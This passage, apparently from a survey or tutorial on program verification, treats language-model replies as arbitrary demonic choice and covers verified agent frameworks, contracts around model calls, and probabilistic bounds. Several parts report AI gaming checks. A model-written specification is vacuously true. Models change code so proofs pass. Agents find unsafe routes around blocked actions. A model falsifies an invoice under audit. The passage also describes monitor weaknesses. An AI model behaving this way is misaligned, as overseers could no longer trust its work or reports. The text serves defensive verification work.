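|---|---|---|
| Boogie | havoc y | a where clause, or an assume command after the havoc |
| WhyML | the expression "any int", or a call to a function declared without a body | an assumption, or the function's postcondition |
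| Dafny | a call to a method without a body | the method's "ensures" clause |
| *SV-LIB 1.0* | (havoc y) | an assume command after the havoc |

In Dafny and WhyML, the unknown component has a name and a specification, so the verifier makes the same assumptions at every call to it. With a bare havoc, the programmer has to repeat the assumption after each havoc or put it in a where clause.

Dafny also has functions without a body, which correspond to the fixed unknown function f discussed earlier, while a method without a body behaves like havoc. The payment program that checks one reply and pays out another would therefore pass verification if the component were declared as a function, but fail if it were declared as a method.

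*SV-LIB 1.0* treats all choice as demonic. It omits angelic choice on the grounds that distinguishing the two makes sense only if a program is treated as a game. Users can ask a tool for this format whether a program is safe for every reply, but not whether some reply would make it succeed.

### External code that calls back

So far, the unknown component has returned a value without affecting the rest of the program. It can do more in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often hold money. When a contract sends money to another contract, the recipient's code may run and may call the sender again before the payment has finished.

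Let m be the money a contract holds, d what it owes to the customer who is withdrawing, and r what it owes to everyone else. The contract should always satisfy the invariant I, m ≥ d + r. Its withdrawal procedure is

```
a := d;
m := m − a;  send(a);
d := 0
```

Suppose m = 100, d = 20 and r = 80. During send, the customer's code calls the procedure again. Since d is still 20, the contract pays another 20. It ends up with 60 but owes 80. In 2016 an attacker used this kind of callback to take about 3.6 million ether from The DAO, an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain.

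A verifier that models send as changing nothing would miss the attack. Applying havoc to m, d and r goes too far the other way, since the proof then knows nothing about the money after any payment, even in a correct contract. But outside code can't write to the contract's variables directly. It can only call the contract's public procedures, and the verifier can check that each of them preserves I. So a better encoding of send is

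```
assert I;
havoc m, d, r;
assume I
```

This resembles the encoding of a loop, for a similar reason: the number of callbacks is unknown, but each one preserves I. In the faulty procedure, the assertion fails because m is 80 there and d + r is 100. Moving d := 0 before the payment fixes the procedure. Even then, d = 0 is not a valid postcondition, because the customer's code might make a new deposit during the call.

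SMTChecker, the verifier built into the compiler for the smart contract language Solidity, treats every external call as a call to unknown code. It does this even when the other contract's source is available, because a different contract may be at that address when the program runs.

Other verifiers let a program protect part of its memory during a call. *Towards Trustworthy Automated Program Verifiers* (Parthasarathy, Dardinier and colleagues, 2024) describes how Viper does this with permissions, which are fractions between 0 and 1. Reading a memory location requires any positive fraction, and writing to it requires the full permission. A call transfers the permissions listed in its precondition from the caller to the callee. If the caller gives up all its permission to a location, the value there becomes arbitrary. If the caller keeps half, the value stays the same during the call, because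 no other code can hold the full permission needed to change it.

A language model that can use tools before it replies is much like the recipient of a payment. If one of its tools makes payments from the account, the call to the model needs `assert b ≥ 0; havoc y, b; assume b ≥ 0`, and each tool must preserve `b ≥ 0`. The program must also compare `y` with `b` after the call, because the balance it read beforehand may be out of date.

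## Agent software verified for every model output

A language model only produces text, so when an agent deletes a file or pays an invoice, ordinary code carries out the action. People can prove properties of that code, and two projects from 2026 proved properties that hold for every reply a model could give. Moon and Varshney verified software that carries out a model's requests, while *SEVerA* verifies programs that use the values a model returns.

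### An agent framework as a transition system

PocketFlow is a small Python framework for building agents as graphs. Each node does one piece of work, such as prompting a model to choose the next step, and then returns the name of an action. The framework follows the edge with that label to the next node. Moon and Varshney set out to prove that the framework carries out an action only if a given policy allows it.

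In their proof, as described earlier, the model is a Dafny method without a body, so it may return any value of the type Action. For PocketFlow, this type has four kinds of action. They describe the framework as a labelled transition system, which consists of

- a set of states, one of which is the initial state,
- the set of actions that the model may request,
- a set of boundary events, which are effects outside the framework, such as reading a file,
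- a transition relation, which lists the events and next states that may follow from each state and action.

Every state needs at least one transition for every action, so no request can leave the system stuck. If the framework rejects a request, it makes a transition whose event has no effect.

A policy is a condition on a single transition. It may mention the state before, the action, the event and the state after. Take an agent with 100 euros to spend, where the model may request a payment of any integer y and b′ stands for the value of b after the step:

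```
state:    b, the money left, initially 100
step:     if 0 ≤ y ≤ b:    b′ = b − y,   event "pay y"
          otherwise:        b′ = b,       event "nothing"
policy:   b′ ≥ 0
```

### Forward simulation

The state of a real framework includes a history, a current node and several counters, and most of this is irrelevant to the policy. Moon and Varshney therefore prove that the policy holds for a simpler, abstract machine. They then show that the abstract machine can match everything the detailed one does, using a proof called a forward simulation.

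For the spending agent, the abstract machine could record only the total paid so far, m:

```
state:    m, the money paid, initially 0
step:     if y ≥ 0 and m + y ≤ 100:    m′ = m + y,   event "pay y"
          otherwise:                    m′ = m,       event "nothing"
policy:   m′ ≤ 100
```

The prover has to supply a relation between the states of the two machines and another between their events. Here the states are related if b = 100 − m, and two events are related if they are the same. Three conditions then need proof:

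1. The two initial states are related.
2. Whenever two states are related and the detailed machine can take a step on some action, the abstract machine can take a step on the same action. The two events are related, and so are the two states afterwards.
3. If the abstract step satisfies the abstract policy, the matching detailed step satisfies the detailed policy.

The first condition holds because 100 = 100 − 0. For the second, suppose b = 100 − m. Then y ≤ b is equivalent to m + y ≤ 100, so either both machines pay or both reject. After a payment, b − y = 100 − (m + y), and a rejection changes neither state. The third holds because b′ = 100 − m′, so m′ ≤ 100 implies b′ ≥ 0.

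Suppose a programmer forgets the test 0 ≤ y in the detailed machine. A request for −50 then raises b to 150. This satisfies the policy b′ ≥ 0, but the abstract machine rejects the request and emits "nothing", so the simulation's second condition fails.

Every step of the detailed machine must have a counterpart in the abstract machine, but the abstract machine may have steps that the detailed one never takes. The implementation may therefore remove choices, as in the refinement of single commands. Unlike in that refinement, the two machines may have different variables.

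### The soundness theorem

By the theorem, if the abstract machine satisfies its policy at every step for every infinite sequence of actions, and the three simulation conditions hold, then the detailed machine satisfies its own policy at every step, whatever model supplies the actions. A model here is any function from the history so far to the next action.

The proof is short:

1. Take any model and any run of the detailed machine with that model.
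2. The initial states are related, by the first condition.
3. The second condition gives an abstract step on the same action as the first detailed step, and the states after it are related again. Repeating this for each later step builds a whole run of the abstract machine.
4. This run uses exactly the actions that the model chose. The abstract machine is safe for every sequence of actions, so it is safe for this one.
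5. Each abstract step therefore satisfies the abstract policy, and by the third condition each detailed step satisfies the detailed policy.

Step 4 needs the demonic reading because a proof that the abstract machine is safe only for a sensible model's requests might not cover the sequence in the run built in step 3. The spending agent is safe for every sequence, since m starts at 0 and changes only if the new total is at most 100.

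This theorem compares two versions of the software around the model, both receiving the same actions, whereas the general theorem on replacement compared a model with havoc.

### The PocketFlow proof

The policy for PocketFlow allows the framework to read files inside a workspace directory, to call tools on an allowed list, and to take steps until it reaches a maximum number. The framework records only permitted events, so three invariants follow:

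```
every recorded file path starts with the workspace root
every recorded tool call is on the allowed list
step_count ≤ max_steps
```

If the first invariant's test compares paths as plain text, /work/../secret passes because it starts with /work, although an operating system would resolve it to /secret. Other code would have to simplify the path before the test. Moon and Varshney say that Dafny cannot detect this kind of failure, in which a policy does not capture what its author intended.

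In a pipeline of seven phases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the agent's code, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the specifications and proofs, and Dafny checked them. The researchers ran the pipeline four times on two workflows, one that reads files and one that looks up documents before answering. Dafny accepted the final proof for every path through the two workflow graphs, in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens, so finding the proofs took far more computation than checking them.

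Dafny then translates the verified program into Python. The researchers tested the Python program with mixtures of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only the permitted ones.

The guarantee for a deployed agent depends on what Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity, the assumption that everything the agent can do to the outside world passes through the typed interface. If the agent can also reach the network directly, the theorem doesn't cover what it sends. Very powerful actions cause a similar problem. If the policy allows a tool that runs arbitrary shell commands, a command can delete whatever the operating system lets it delete. Moon and Varshney recommend running the agent in a sandbox as well, which also limits the damage from bugs in Python or the operating system.

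The policy also can't express whether the agent tells the truth. An agent might read a permitted file and misreport its contents, and every boundary event would still comply with the policy.

The policy also does not require the agent to get anything done, since a framework that rejects every request satisfies it. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment with agents that carry out transactions for customers. Even when 94 per cent of unsafe actions were blocked, the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues want this result replicated because it comes from a single study.

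### A rule about an empty list

Since a model wrote the specifications, Moon and Varshney needed some protection against worthless ones. One precaution was an "information barrier". The model wrote the safety property from a description of the interface and a template, without seeing the implementation, so it could not simply restate what the code already did. Each specification then had to pass three gates:

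- **Resolution:** Dafny can parse and type-check it within 30 seconds.
- **Vacuity:** the proof fails if one strips the invariant down to almost nothing and empties the lemmas.
- **Discrimination:** the proof fails if a model inserts a plausible mistake into it.

For comparison, the researchers also ran the pipeline without the barrier, and the document workflow then produced a specification with a hole in it. This workflow may read only documents on an approved list, and it records them in a variable called docs_read. The template had no such variable. It had a list called tool_calls and the rule that every entry must be an allowed tool:

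```
for every c in tool_calls:  c is in allowed_tools
```

Claude could see from the code that this workflow had no list of allowed tools, so it wrote a specification in which tool_calls starts empty and never changes. The rule about tool_calls is true in every state because there are no entries to check. No rule covered the documents. The specification passed all three gates, and Dafny verified it.

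The gates missed the problem because they deliberately break the part of the proof that connects the two machines. That part was still nontrivial, so the broken versions failed as they should. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each list in the policy can be non-empty in some reachable state. One could also have the verifier try to prove that tool_calls is always empty, and treat a successful proof as a warning.

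With the barrier in place, Claude used `tool_calls` to represent the documents and `allowed_tools` to represent the approved ones. The rule then restricted which documents the agent could read. But someone reading the verified property has to know about this substitution, because the property mentions only tools.

### A contract around each model call

*SEVerA* is for agents that an AI model writes and developers then improve by retraining the models inside them. Retraining changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its replies, so a proof about the agent has to hold for all possible parameters.

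Every model call in such an agent has a precondition, a postcondition C and a fallback. The system wraps the call in the following code, where x is the input:

```
err := "";
repeat at most K times:
    y := extract(model(prompt(x, err)));
    if C(x, y) then return y;
    err := the parts of C that y fails
return fallback(x, y)
```

This is the capped retry loop with an arbitrary check in place of 0 ≤ y ≤ 30. It also passes the model a description of what was wrong with the last attempt. The experiments used K = 5.

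The program has to evaluate C on actual values, so C may not contain "for all" or "there is", and every function it uses must be computable. Dafny proves in advance that the fallback satisfies C whenever the precondition holds. Every value the wrapped call returns has either passed the check or come from the fallback, so it satisfies C. This argument does not depend on the model's parameters, so it holds for any parameter values.

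Dafny verifies the whole agent using only the contracts of these calls, much as Boogie uses a procedure's specification. This proves that for every input satisfying the agent's precondition, the agent's output satisfies the postcondition, before and after any retraining.

The loop also has to stop. K is finite, Dafny proves that the prompt and fallback code terminate, and the paper defines a language model as a generator with a limit on the length of its output. In practice, each call would still need a timeout.

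### Parameters between two bounds

A small example in the paper uses a neural network that has to choose a number between l and u. Its contract and fallback are

```
boundedParam(l, u)
precondition:    l ≤ u
postcondition:   l ≤ r ≤ u          where r is the result
fallback:        min(max(l, y), u)
```

If the network returns y = 2.7 for the range from 1 to 1.5, the check fails, and if the network keeps returning 2.7, the fallback returns 1.5. If it keeps returning −3, the fallback returns 1. Since max(l, y) is at least l, its minimum with u is also at least l when l ≤ u. The precondition l ≤ u is necessary because with l = 2 and u = 1 the fallback would return 1, which is below l.

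The rest of the program can treat the call as the specification statement r:[l ≤ u, l ≤ r ≤ u].

The paper uses this call to recover a formula from noisy data. The true formula is √(1.23·x) for x ≥ 0, which the system doesn't know. It knows only two lower bounds that its answer f must respect:

```
0 ≤ x ≤ 1:   f(x) ≥ x^0.8
x ≥ 1:       f(x) ≥ √x
```

The model that writes the agents first proposed f(x) = a·x + b, with a and b both coming from boundedParam(0, 1). Dafny rejected it. The contracts allow a = 0 and b = 0, which gives f(1) = 0, but the bounds require at least 1. A second proposal was

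```
if x ≤ 0 then return 0;
a := boundedParam(1, 1.5);
d := boundedParam(0.5, 0.8);
return a · x^d
```

For x between 0 and 1, a smaller exponent gives a larger power, so d ≤ 0.8 implies x^d ≥ x^0.8. For x ≥ 1, a larger exponent gives a larger power, so d ≥ 0.5 implies x^d ≥ √x. Multiplying by a ≥ 1 cannot lower the result, so both bounds hold for every a and d that the two calls can return.

The system trained the two networks only after this, and they produced a = 1.11 and d = 0.503. The true values are √1.23 (about 1.109) and 0.5. Even before training, the formula would have satisfied the bounds, though it would have fitted the data badly.

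### Two calls with the same input

*SEVerA* writes each wrapped call as a function, and its proofs state the contract for the value G(x), where G is the call and x its input. As with the fixed unknown function f earlier, a prover may then assume that equal inputs give equal outputs. Consider a program that asks for two numbers in the same range:

```
a := boundedParam(0, 1);
b := boundedParam(0, 1);
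r := a − b
{ r = 0 }
```

Under that assumption, a and b are equal and the proof succeeds. But the system gives each call in the program text its own parameters. After training, the first call might return 0.2 and the second 0.9, making r −0.7. The contract alone guarantees only −1 ≤ r ≤ 1.

The notation therefore allows an inference that is false when the program runs. The guarantee for a single call does not depend on this inference, because the check applies to the value that call returned. The agents printed in the paper are also unaffected, since their postconditions follow from the contracts alone. The risk is that a future agent's proof will use the equality. Declaring the calls as Dafny methods instead of functions would remove the risk, and so would adding each call's number to its input, as the LLMbda calculus does.

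### Scores and fallbacks

If the fallback always ran, every proof would go through but the agents would be useless, so the experiments matter as much as the theorem. In the main experiment, an agent had to add missing loop invariants and other annotations to a Dafny program so that Dafny could verify it. The contract required the output to be parsable and to differ from the original only in its annotations. This rules out a known way of cheating, in which a model changes the program itself until the proof works.

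All four methods below used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025. "Solved" means the program verified and was otherwise unchanged, and "violations" are outputs that broke the contract.

| Method | HumanEvalDafny: solved | Violations | DafnyBench: solved | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone | 73.7% | 8.1% | 68.7% | 10.3% |
| Earlier hand-written agent | 86.9% | 4.0% | 81.6% | 8.2% |
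| Agents generated without contracts | 84.8% | 5.1% | 79.2% | 7.9% |
| Agents generated with contracts | 97.0% | 0.0% | 89.1% | 0.0% |

The proof predicts the zeros in the last row. The 97.0 per cent is an experimental result that no theorem guarantees. An agent that always returns the original program, as the fallback does here, meets the contract on every input.

The fallback supplied the final output for 5.1 per cent of the programs in HumanEvalDafny and 7.9 per cent in DafnyBench. It sometimes succeeds, because some programs verify without any additions. When *SEVerA* leaves these cases out, the lead over the hand-written agent shrinks from 10.1 to 8.1 percentage points on HumanEvalDafny and from 7.5 to 5.9 on DafnyBench. Most of the improvement therefore came from replies that passed the check. Without feedback telling the model what was wrong, the fallback rate on HumanEvalDafny rose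 to 9.1 per cent and the score fell to 88.8.

The fallback ran more often in a customer-service test with a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B. The contract required every tool call to follow the company's rules, for example on refunds, and the fallback passed the customer to a human. It ran in 15.6 per cent of the retail cases and 21.6 per cent of the airline cases. The agents still resolved 53.6 and 52.6 per cent of the requests, compared with 42.2 and 39.4 per cent for an earlier agent that also committed no violations.

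This outcome is much better than in the experiment Dantas and colleagues describe, where blocking unsafe actions left almost no tasks completed, though the tests differ in too many ways for a direct comparison. One plausible reason for the better outcome is that these agents are told which rule they broke and can try again before anything is executed.

### What each proof leaves to trusted code

Both projects prove something for every reply, but they start and finish in different places:

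| | PocketFlow proof | Proofs with wrapped calls |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown part | Any sequence of typed actions | Any text or number from the model |
| Proved | Every modelled effect obeys the policy, in runs of any length | The agent's output satisfies its postcondition, for every valid input |
| After a bad reply | The framework rejects it | The program asks again, then uses the fallback |
| Trusted | The policy, the code that supplies actions, and the claim that all effects pass through the interface | The specification, and the contracts and axioms of library functions |

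Both also trust Dafny and its translation into Python.

A bug in the code that turns a model's text into an action can make the agent do the wrong thing, but not something the policy forbids. If the bug turns a request for one file into a request for another, the framework still applies the policy to the file it actually reads. The proof would fail only if this code could cause effects of its own or pass on a value outside the action type.

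The proofs with wrapped calls depend more on the library functions being correct. One of these functions, noDiff, checks whether two programs are the same apart from annotations. If it wrongly returns true, an agent can change a program without breaking its contract. The fallback also depends on the axiom that noDiff returns true when a program is compared with itself. Dafny assumes this axiom without proof, along with a similar one in the customer-service test, that handing the customer to a human never breaks the rules.

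These proofs also assume that library functions are pure, meaning they only return a value. A tool that books a flight while the agent is still deciding would break this assumption. The PocketFlow proof is better suited to such tools because its policy is about effects. One could combine the two approaches by using a wrapped call to choose an action and a verified framework to decide whether to carry it out.

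A third project makes the opposite choice about the model. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4Agent*, describe agent workflows in the proof assistant Lean and give each model step a precondition and a postcondition. They then assume that whenever the precondition holds, the model can produce a result that satisfies the postcondition:

```
precondition holds   ⇒   there is a result that satisfies the postcondition
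```

This is the angelic reading of a model call. A proof in this system shows that the steps fit together if every step goes well. Verification can catch a step that reads a data field no earlier step produces, for instance, but it doesn't protect against a bad reply. Wang and colleagues therefore check the postconditions again on records of actual runs, partly with a language model as the judge. The proofs were still useful for design. In tests with five models, workflows that passed verification did 11.94 per cent better on average than those that failed it.

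### Contracts in ordinary agent software

Most agents have no proofs of any kind. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 40 popular open-source systems, including the coding agents Codex and Gemini CLI. They found 496 places where a program calls a language model and acts on the reply. About 48 per cent of the outputs determined what the program did next or ran as code, and no person saw 73 per cent of those.

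Weng and colleagues treat each call as a Hoare triple {P} C {Q} and ask whether the surrounding program ensures Q. They found checks in code both before and after the call at 82 per cent of call sites. But the programs failed to meet 63 per cent of the constraints the calls needed, and only 5.3 per cent of call sites met all their constraints.

An example from STORM, a system that writes encyclopedia-style articles, shows how a check can exist and still be too weak. STORM asks a model whether a topic is appropriate and tells it to answer "Yes." or to begin with "No". The code then does the following:

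```
y := model(p);
if y starts with "No" then reject else approve
{ approved  ⇒  y = "Yes." }
```

With havoc in place of the call, the weakest precondition is false, because both y = "no" and an empty reply lead to approval. Approving only if y = "Yes." would fix the program. Approval still wouldn't show that the topic is appropriate, because the model may answer "Yes." to anything.

Gemini CLI had a similar fault in an optional safety feature that asks a model whether a tool call complies with a security policy. The code allowed the call if the model's reply was empty or unreadable, or if the request to the model failed. Five of the six exit paths in the function that performs this check approved the call.

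To count missing constraints, the researchers needed to know what each call ought to guarantee, and the code can't reveal a check that nobody wrote. They divided the work among four AI agents, all running on GPT-5.6 Sol:

1. The first agent read the code around a call and described the call's purpose, without mentioning how the program currently formats, parses or checks anything.
2. The second saw only this description. It listed the ways the call could fail and proposed constraints to prevent them. Each constraint needed a counterexample showing that a failure could occur without it, had to allow every legitimate reply, and could not repeat another constraint.
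3. The third saw only the code and listed the constraints that the program already had.
4. The fourth compared the two lists.

The second step resembles the information barrier in the PocketFlow pipeline. In both, whoever writes the requirements cannot see the code and so cannot copy its omissions. Some information can still get through because the first agent reads the code. Human reviewers flagged 48 descriptions as too close to the implementation, but excluding those calls changed the share of unmet constraints by less than one percentage point.

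The larger uncertainty is what counts as a requirement. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts might have chosen slightly different constraints. Two reviewers checked each expected constraint without seeing the code and agreed closely, but all the reviewers were co-authors. They were also judging a finished list, which is easier to agree on than a list they had to write themselves.

The figure of 5.3 per cent also depends on counting a site only if it meets every constraint in its contract. The median contract had four constraints, and if each held independently with probability 0.37, all four would hold in about 2 per cent of cases. With 63 per cent of constraints unmet, hardly any site could be expected to pass, even though a typical site met a third of its constraints.

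The verified agents might not do well by this standard either. It covers everything a call should do, and the proofs guarantee only a few chosen properties, though they guarantee those completely. Neither proof covers the expected constraints on meaning, such as whether a summary is faithful to its source.

The study also sorts constraints by how strongly a program enforces them. At the weakest level, a constraint appears only in the prompt, so the program in effect assumes that the model will comply. At the next level, code checks the constraint after the model replies, as the wrapped calls do. The strongest level makes violation impossible, for example by never offering the model a certain tool or by using a narrow action type. Only 25 per cent of the constraints that needed this protection had it. Another 268 constraints, such as a limit on the length of a list, appeared only in a prompt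 although code could easily have checked them.

Of 1,697 unmet constraints, the researchers judged only 290 to be exploitable, and in 114 of these cases enforcing the constraint would have blocked or narrowed the attack. The 114 cases came from 60 separate faults, 38 of which caused a failure in tests. Some faults could cause failures without an attacker. In the assistant JARVIS, for example, a model had to pick a tool from an empty list. In all five runs it named a tool that existed elsewhere in the system, and the program accepted it.

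For each of the 38 faults, the researchers wrote a small patch that enforced the missing constraint in code. The patches stopped the original failure every time and completely fixed 23 of the faults. Fixing some of the other 15 would have required judging what a reply means, which no simple check could do.

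## Probability and secrecy under demonic choice

A retry loop with five tries reaches its fallback only when all five of the model's replies fail a check. If each reply passes with probability 0.9, independently of the others, that happens with probability 0.1⁵, or once in 100,000 runs on average. A proof with havoc allows it to happen on every run. The proof still guarantees the shop's owner an acceptable discount, but it doesn't show how many customers will get one that the model proposed.

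The figure of one in 100,000 assumes that the five tries are independent. Suppose 90 per cent of the prompts always produce a valid reply and the other 10 per cent never do. A single reply still passes with probability 0.9, but all five tries fail for one customer in ten. People often assume independence for convenience. Leoveanu-Condrei (2025), in *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design*, puts contracts around model calls and multiplies the success rates of different groups of checks, "even though dependencies may exist". The retry loop needs only the weaker assumption that each reply passes with probability at least 0.9, whatever the earlier replies were.

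### Numbers in place of predicates

Annabelle McIver and Carroll Morgan extended weakest preconditions to programs with random choice. They replaced predicates with expectations, which assign a non-negative number to every state. A predicate Q becomes the expectation [Q], which is 1 where Q holds and 0 elsewhere. For an expectation f, wp(S, f) is the lowest average value of f after S that the demon's choices can produce. So wp(S, [Q]) is the least probability that S ends in a state satisfying Q.

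Let S ⊕ₚ T be the command that runs S with probability p and T otherwise. The main rules are

```
wp(x := E, f)     =   f with E in place of x
wp(S; T, f)       =   wp(S, wp(T, f))
wp(S ⊕ₚ T, f)     =   p·wp(S, f) + (1 − p)·wp(T, f)
wp(S ⊓ T, f)      =   the smaller of wp(S, f) and wp(T, f)
wp(havoc y, f)    =   the infimum of f over all values of y
```

Without random choice, and with 0 and 1 as the only values, these are the earlier rules.

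Cock (2012), in *Verifying Probabilistic Correctness in Isabelle with pGCL*, formalized this logic in the proof assistant Isabelle to prove security properties. An attacker who guesses a password at random might guess correctly, so the ordinary weakest precondition of "the guess is wrong" is false in every state. With expectations, the same calculation for a random guess at a four-digit PIN gives 0.9999, the probability that the guess is wrong.

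Refinement, S ⊑ T, now means that wp(S, f) ≤ wp(T, f) for every f, so replacing part of a program with a refinement can raise the least probability of success but never lower it.

For the retry loop, let C be the check. The following command describes a model that returns a valid reply with probability at least 0.9:

```
y:[true, C]  ⊕₀.₉  havoc y
```

With probability 0.9 the demon has to pick a valid reply, and otherwise it may pick anything. Every distribution that gives valid replies a total probability of 0.9 or more is a mixture of this kind. Let v(k) be the least probability of getting a valid reply within k tries. An invalid first reply leaves k − 1 tries, so

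```
v(0)   =   0
v(k)   =   0.9·1 + 0.1·min(1, v(k − 1))   =   0.9 + 0.1·v(k − 1)

v(1) = 0.9     v(2) = 0.99     …     v(5) = 0.99999
```

With plain havoc the second line becomes v(k) = min(1, v(k − 1)), which is 0 for every k.

### A guess before or after the coin

When a program mixes random and demonic choice, their order matters. Take a coin c and a guess g:

```
flip:    c := 0  ⊕₀.₅  c := 1
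guess:   g := 0  ⊓  g := 1
```

The least probability that the guess matches the coin is 1/2 in one order and 0 in the other:

```
guess; flip:   wp(flip, [g = c])    =   0.5·[g = 0] + 0.5·[g = 1]   =   0.5
               wp(guess, 0.5)       =   min(0.5, 0.5)               =   0.5

flip; guess:   wp(guess, [g = c])   =   min([c = 0], [c = 1])       =   0
               wp(flip, 0)          =   0.5·0 + 0.5·0               =   0
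```

A demon that chooses the guess g after the coin c is flipped can see c, so it can always miss or always match. The least probabilities of g = c and g ≠ c are therefore both 0.

This affects how to write a program that audits a model. Suppose a model prepares two invoices and falsifies one, and the program inspects one at random. If the program draws the invoice after the model has finished, it catches the false one with probability 1/2. If it draws first, the proof can guarantee only a probability of 0, even when the program never shows the draw to the model, because havoc may depend on every variable in the state. The programmer can usually fix this by moving the draw to after the model finishes.

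Cock's main example, the Monty Hall game, depends on order in the same way. A demonic host hides a prize behind one of three doors, the contestant picks a door at random, and the host opens another door with no prize behind it. A contestant who then switches wins with probability at least 2/3, and one who stays wins with probability at least 1/3. If the host could hide the prize after hearing the guess, both lower bounds would be 0.

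The same issue limits a proof rule in the logic that Zilberstein, Kozen and colleagues (2025), in *A Demonic Outcome Logic for Randomized Nondeterminism*, developed. The conditions in its triples describe whole distributions. "φ ⊕ₚ ψ" means that a share p of the probability satisfies φ and the rest satisfies ψ, and "φ & ψ" means the same for some unknown share. The rule for demonic choice is

```
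from    {P} S {φ}   and   {P} T {ψ}
infer   {P} S ⊓ T {φ & ψ}
```

Here P must be an ordinary condition on single states. Suppose instead that P is "c is 0 or 1, with probability 1/2 each", which flip establishes. From there, g := 0 and g := 1 each match the coin with probability 1/2. The rule would then imply that the guess matches with probability 1/2 whatever the demon does, which is false. A correct proof first splits P into the cases c = 0 and c = 1 and applies the rule to each. In both cases the guess matches with some unknown probability, so the proof gives no information about the match.

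The logic allows demonic choice only from finite sets, for the reasons Apt and Plotkin gave. A model call with a token limit satisfies this restriction.

Zilberstein and colleagues also give a rule for loops that stop with probability 1. In one example, each pass either lowers x by 1 or lets an adversary reset it to any number from 1 to 5, with probability 1/2 each, until x reaches 0. Even if the adversary always chooses 5, the loop eventually lowers x five times in a row and stops. An endless run is possible but has probability 0. The rule requires an invariant and a bounded variant that each pass lowers with at least some fixed positive probability.

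This rule applies to the unlimited retry loop if each reply is valid with probability at least 0.9. The variant is 1 while the reply is invalid and 0 once it is valid. The loop then stops with probability 1, whereas under havoc its weakest precondition was false.

### Automating the calculation

Schröer and colleagues automated such proofs with Caesar, a verifier that does for probabilistic programs roughly what Boogie does for ordinary ones. It turns a program and a claimed bound into an inequality between expectations, which it passes to a solver. The claim can be an upper or lower bound on a probability or on an average, such as the expected running time.

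Boogie replaces a procedure call with an assertion, a havoc and an assumption. Schröer and colleagues found that this encoding is unsound for averages. In their example, a procedure tosses a fair coin and aborts on one of the two results. Its specification correctly states that the average of 2·x afterwards is at least x. The caller's specification states that the average of x itself is at least x, which is false because that average is x/2. The assumption checks 2·x against the goal x, and the check fails. With truth values this failure would give false, but with numbers it gives x, which is enough for the caller's false specification to pass. The repair adds a command, validate, that turns every such partial success into 0.

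The repaired encoding is sound but can lose information. If the specification of a model call guarantees a valid reply with probability at least 0.9, the encoding never gives a bound above 0.9 for the call and everything after it. The bound for two tries is therefore 0.9 instead of 0.99. Writing the call as the random choice y:[true, C] ⊕₀.₉ havoc y avoids this loss.

Sometimes a proof doesn't need all the probabilities. *Error Localization, Certificates, and Hints for Probabilistic Program Verification via Slicing* (Schröer, Haase and Katoen, 2025) gives the example of a network that sends each packet along one of two routes with equal probability. One route never loses a packet, the other loses 0.05 per cent, and the goal is to deliver at least 99 per cent. Treating the choice of route as demonic gives min(1, 0.9995) = 0.9995, which still meets the goal. Caesar can find this simpler proof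 by deleting assumptions and checking again. The demonic version would fail for a goal of 99.97 per cent, even though the true delivery rate is 99.975 per cent.

### Bounds for one particular model

Calling a model many times gives only an estimate of a probability like 0.9. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) instead computes lower and upper bounds that are certain to contain the true probability, for one model, one prompt and one check.

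BEAVER needs the model's probabilities for each next token. It builds a tree of partial replies and multiplies the probabilities along each path. It repeatedly takes the most probable reply it has not yet resolved. If that reply is incomplete, BEAVER runs the model once to get every possible next token; otherwise, it applies the check. The lower bound is the total probability of the replies that have passed, and the upper bound is 1 minus the total for those that have failed. For instance, if "Yes" has probability 0.7 and passes, and "No" has probability 0.2 and fails, the true probability of passing lies between 0.7 and 0.8. The bounds are correct whenever the search stops.

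Wadhwa and colleagues tested whether five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters leaked email addresses, wrote insecure code or produced toxic text. Each task had 300 prompts built around adversarial instructions, with replies limited to 16 or 32 tokens. They called a prompt safe if the lower bound was at least 0.9 and risky if the upper bound was below 0.9. On toxicity, Qwen3-4B was safe on 142 prompts and risky on 54, while Llama-3.3-70B was safe on 1 and risky on 279. For insecure code, between 120 and 161 prompts stayed undecided, depending on the model, because the replies that the search had not resolved had too much total probability. Verifying a prompt took about two minutes.

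If BEAVER finds a lower bound of 0.9 on the probability that a reply to the prompt p passes the check C, then the call with prompt p refines y:[true, C] ⊕₀.₉ havoc y. Using this command in place of havoc in a proof gives the bound of 0.99999 for five tries, provided that every try sends the same prompt and draws a fresh reply. A retry that adds an error message to the prompt needs a new bound for the new prompt.

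The proof also applies only to that model, and no longer applies once the model is retrained. BEAVER assumes a sampling temperature of 1, so the proof does not cover other temperatures, which make the choice of words more or less random. Someone who can reach a model only through a supplier's interface usually cannot compute the bound, because BEAVER needs the full next-token probabilities.

A program that puts customers' messages into its prompts would need a bound for every possible message. Wadhwa and colleagues can estimate, with 95 per cent confidence, how many prompts in a given distribution are risky, but an attacker does not draw messages from that distribution. The fallback still has to be correct, because even a bound of 0.99999 allows some bad replies. For a condition that must never fail, such as the limit on the discount, a proof with havoc is still better, and the owner can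 use the probability to judge how often the program will be useful.

### The refinement paradox

Havoc is pessimistic about how often a program succeeds, but it can be too optimistic about secrecy. Let "secret" be a variable that holds 0 or 1, and let y be a variable that everyone can see. Taken as a program in its own right, havoc y gives nothing away, because either value of y is possible whatever the secret is. Yet

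```
havoc y   ⊑   y := secret
```

The assignment terminates, changes only y and gives it a value of the right type, so it meets all three conditions for refining havoc. It also reveals the secret. A program that leaks nothing when analysed with havoc may therefore leak the whole secret once a real component replaces havoc.

The earlier theorem still holds: refinement preserves every property of the form "all final states satisfy Q". Secrecy has a different form. An observer who sees y = 0 stays ignorant of the secret only if there is a possible run with secret = 0 and another with secret = 1, and refinement may remove either of them.

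Computer scientists call this the refinement paradox. McIver and Morgan reply that it is no paradox, since refinement always preserves some properties and not others. Ordinary refinement does not preserve a program's speed, for example. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) similarly explains that refinement preserves the properties described in a specification, but not properties of the specification itself.

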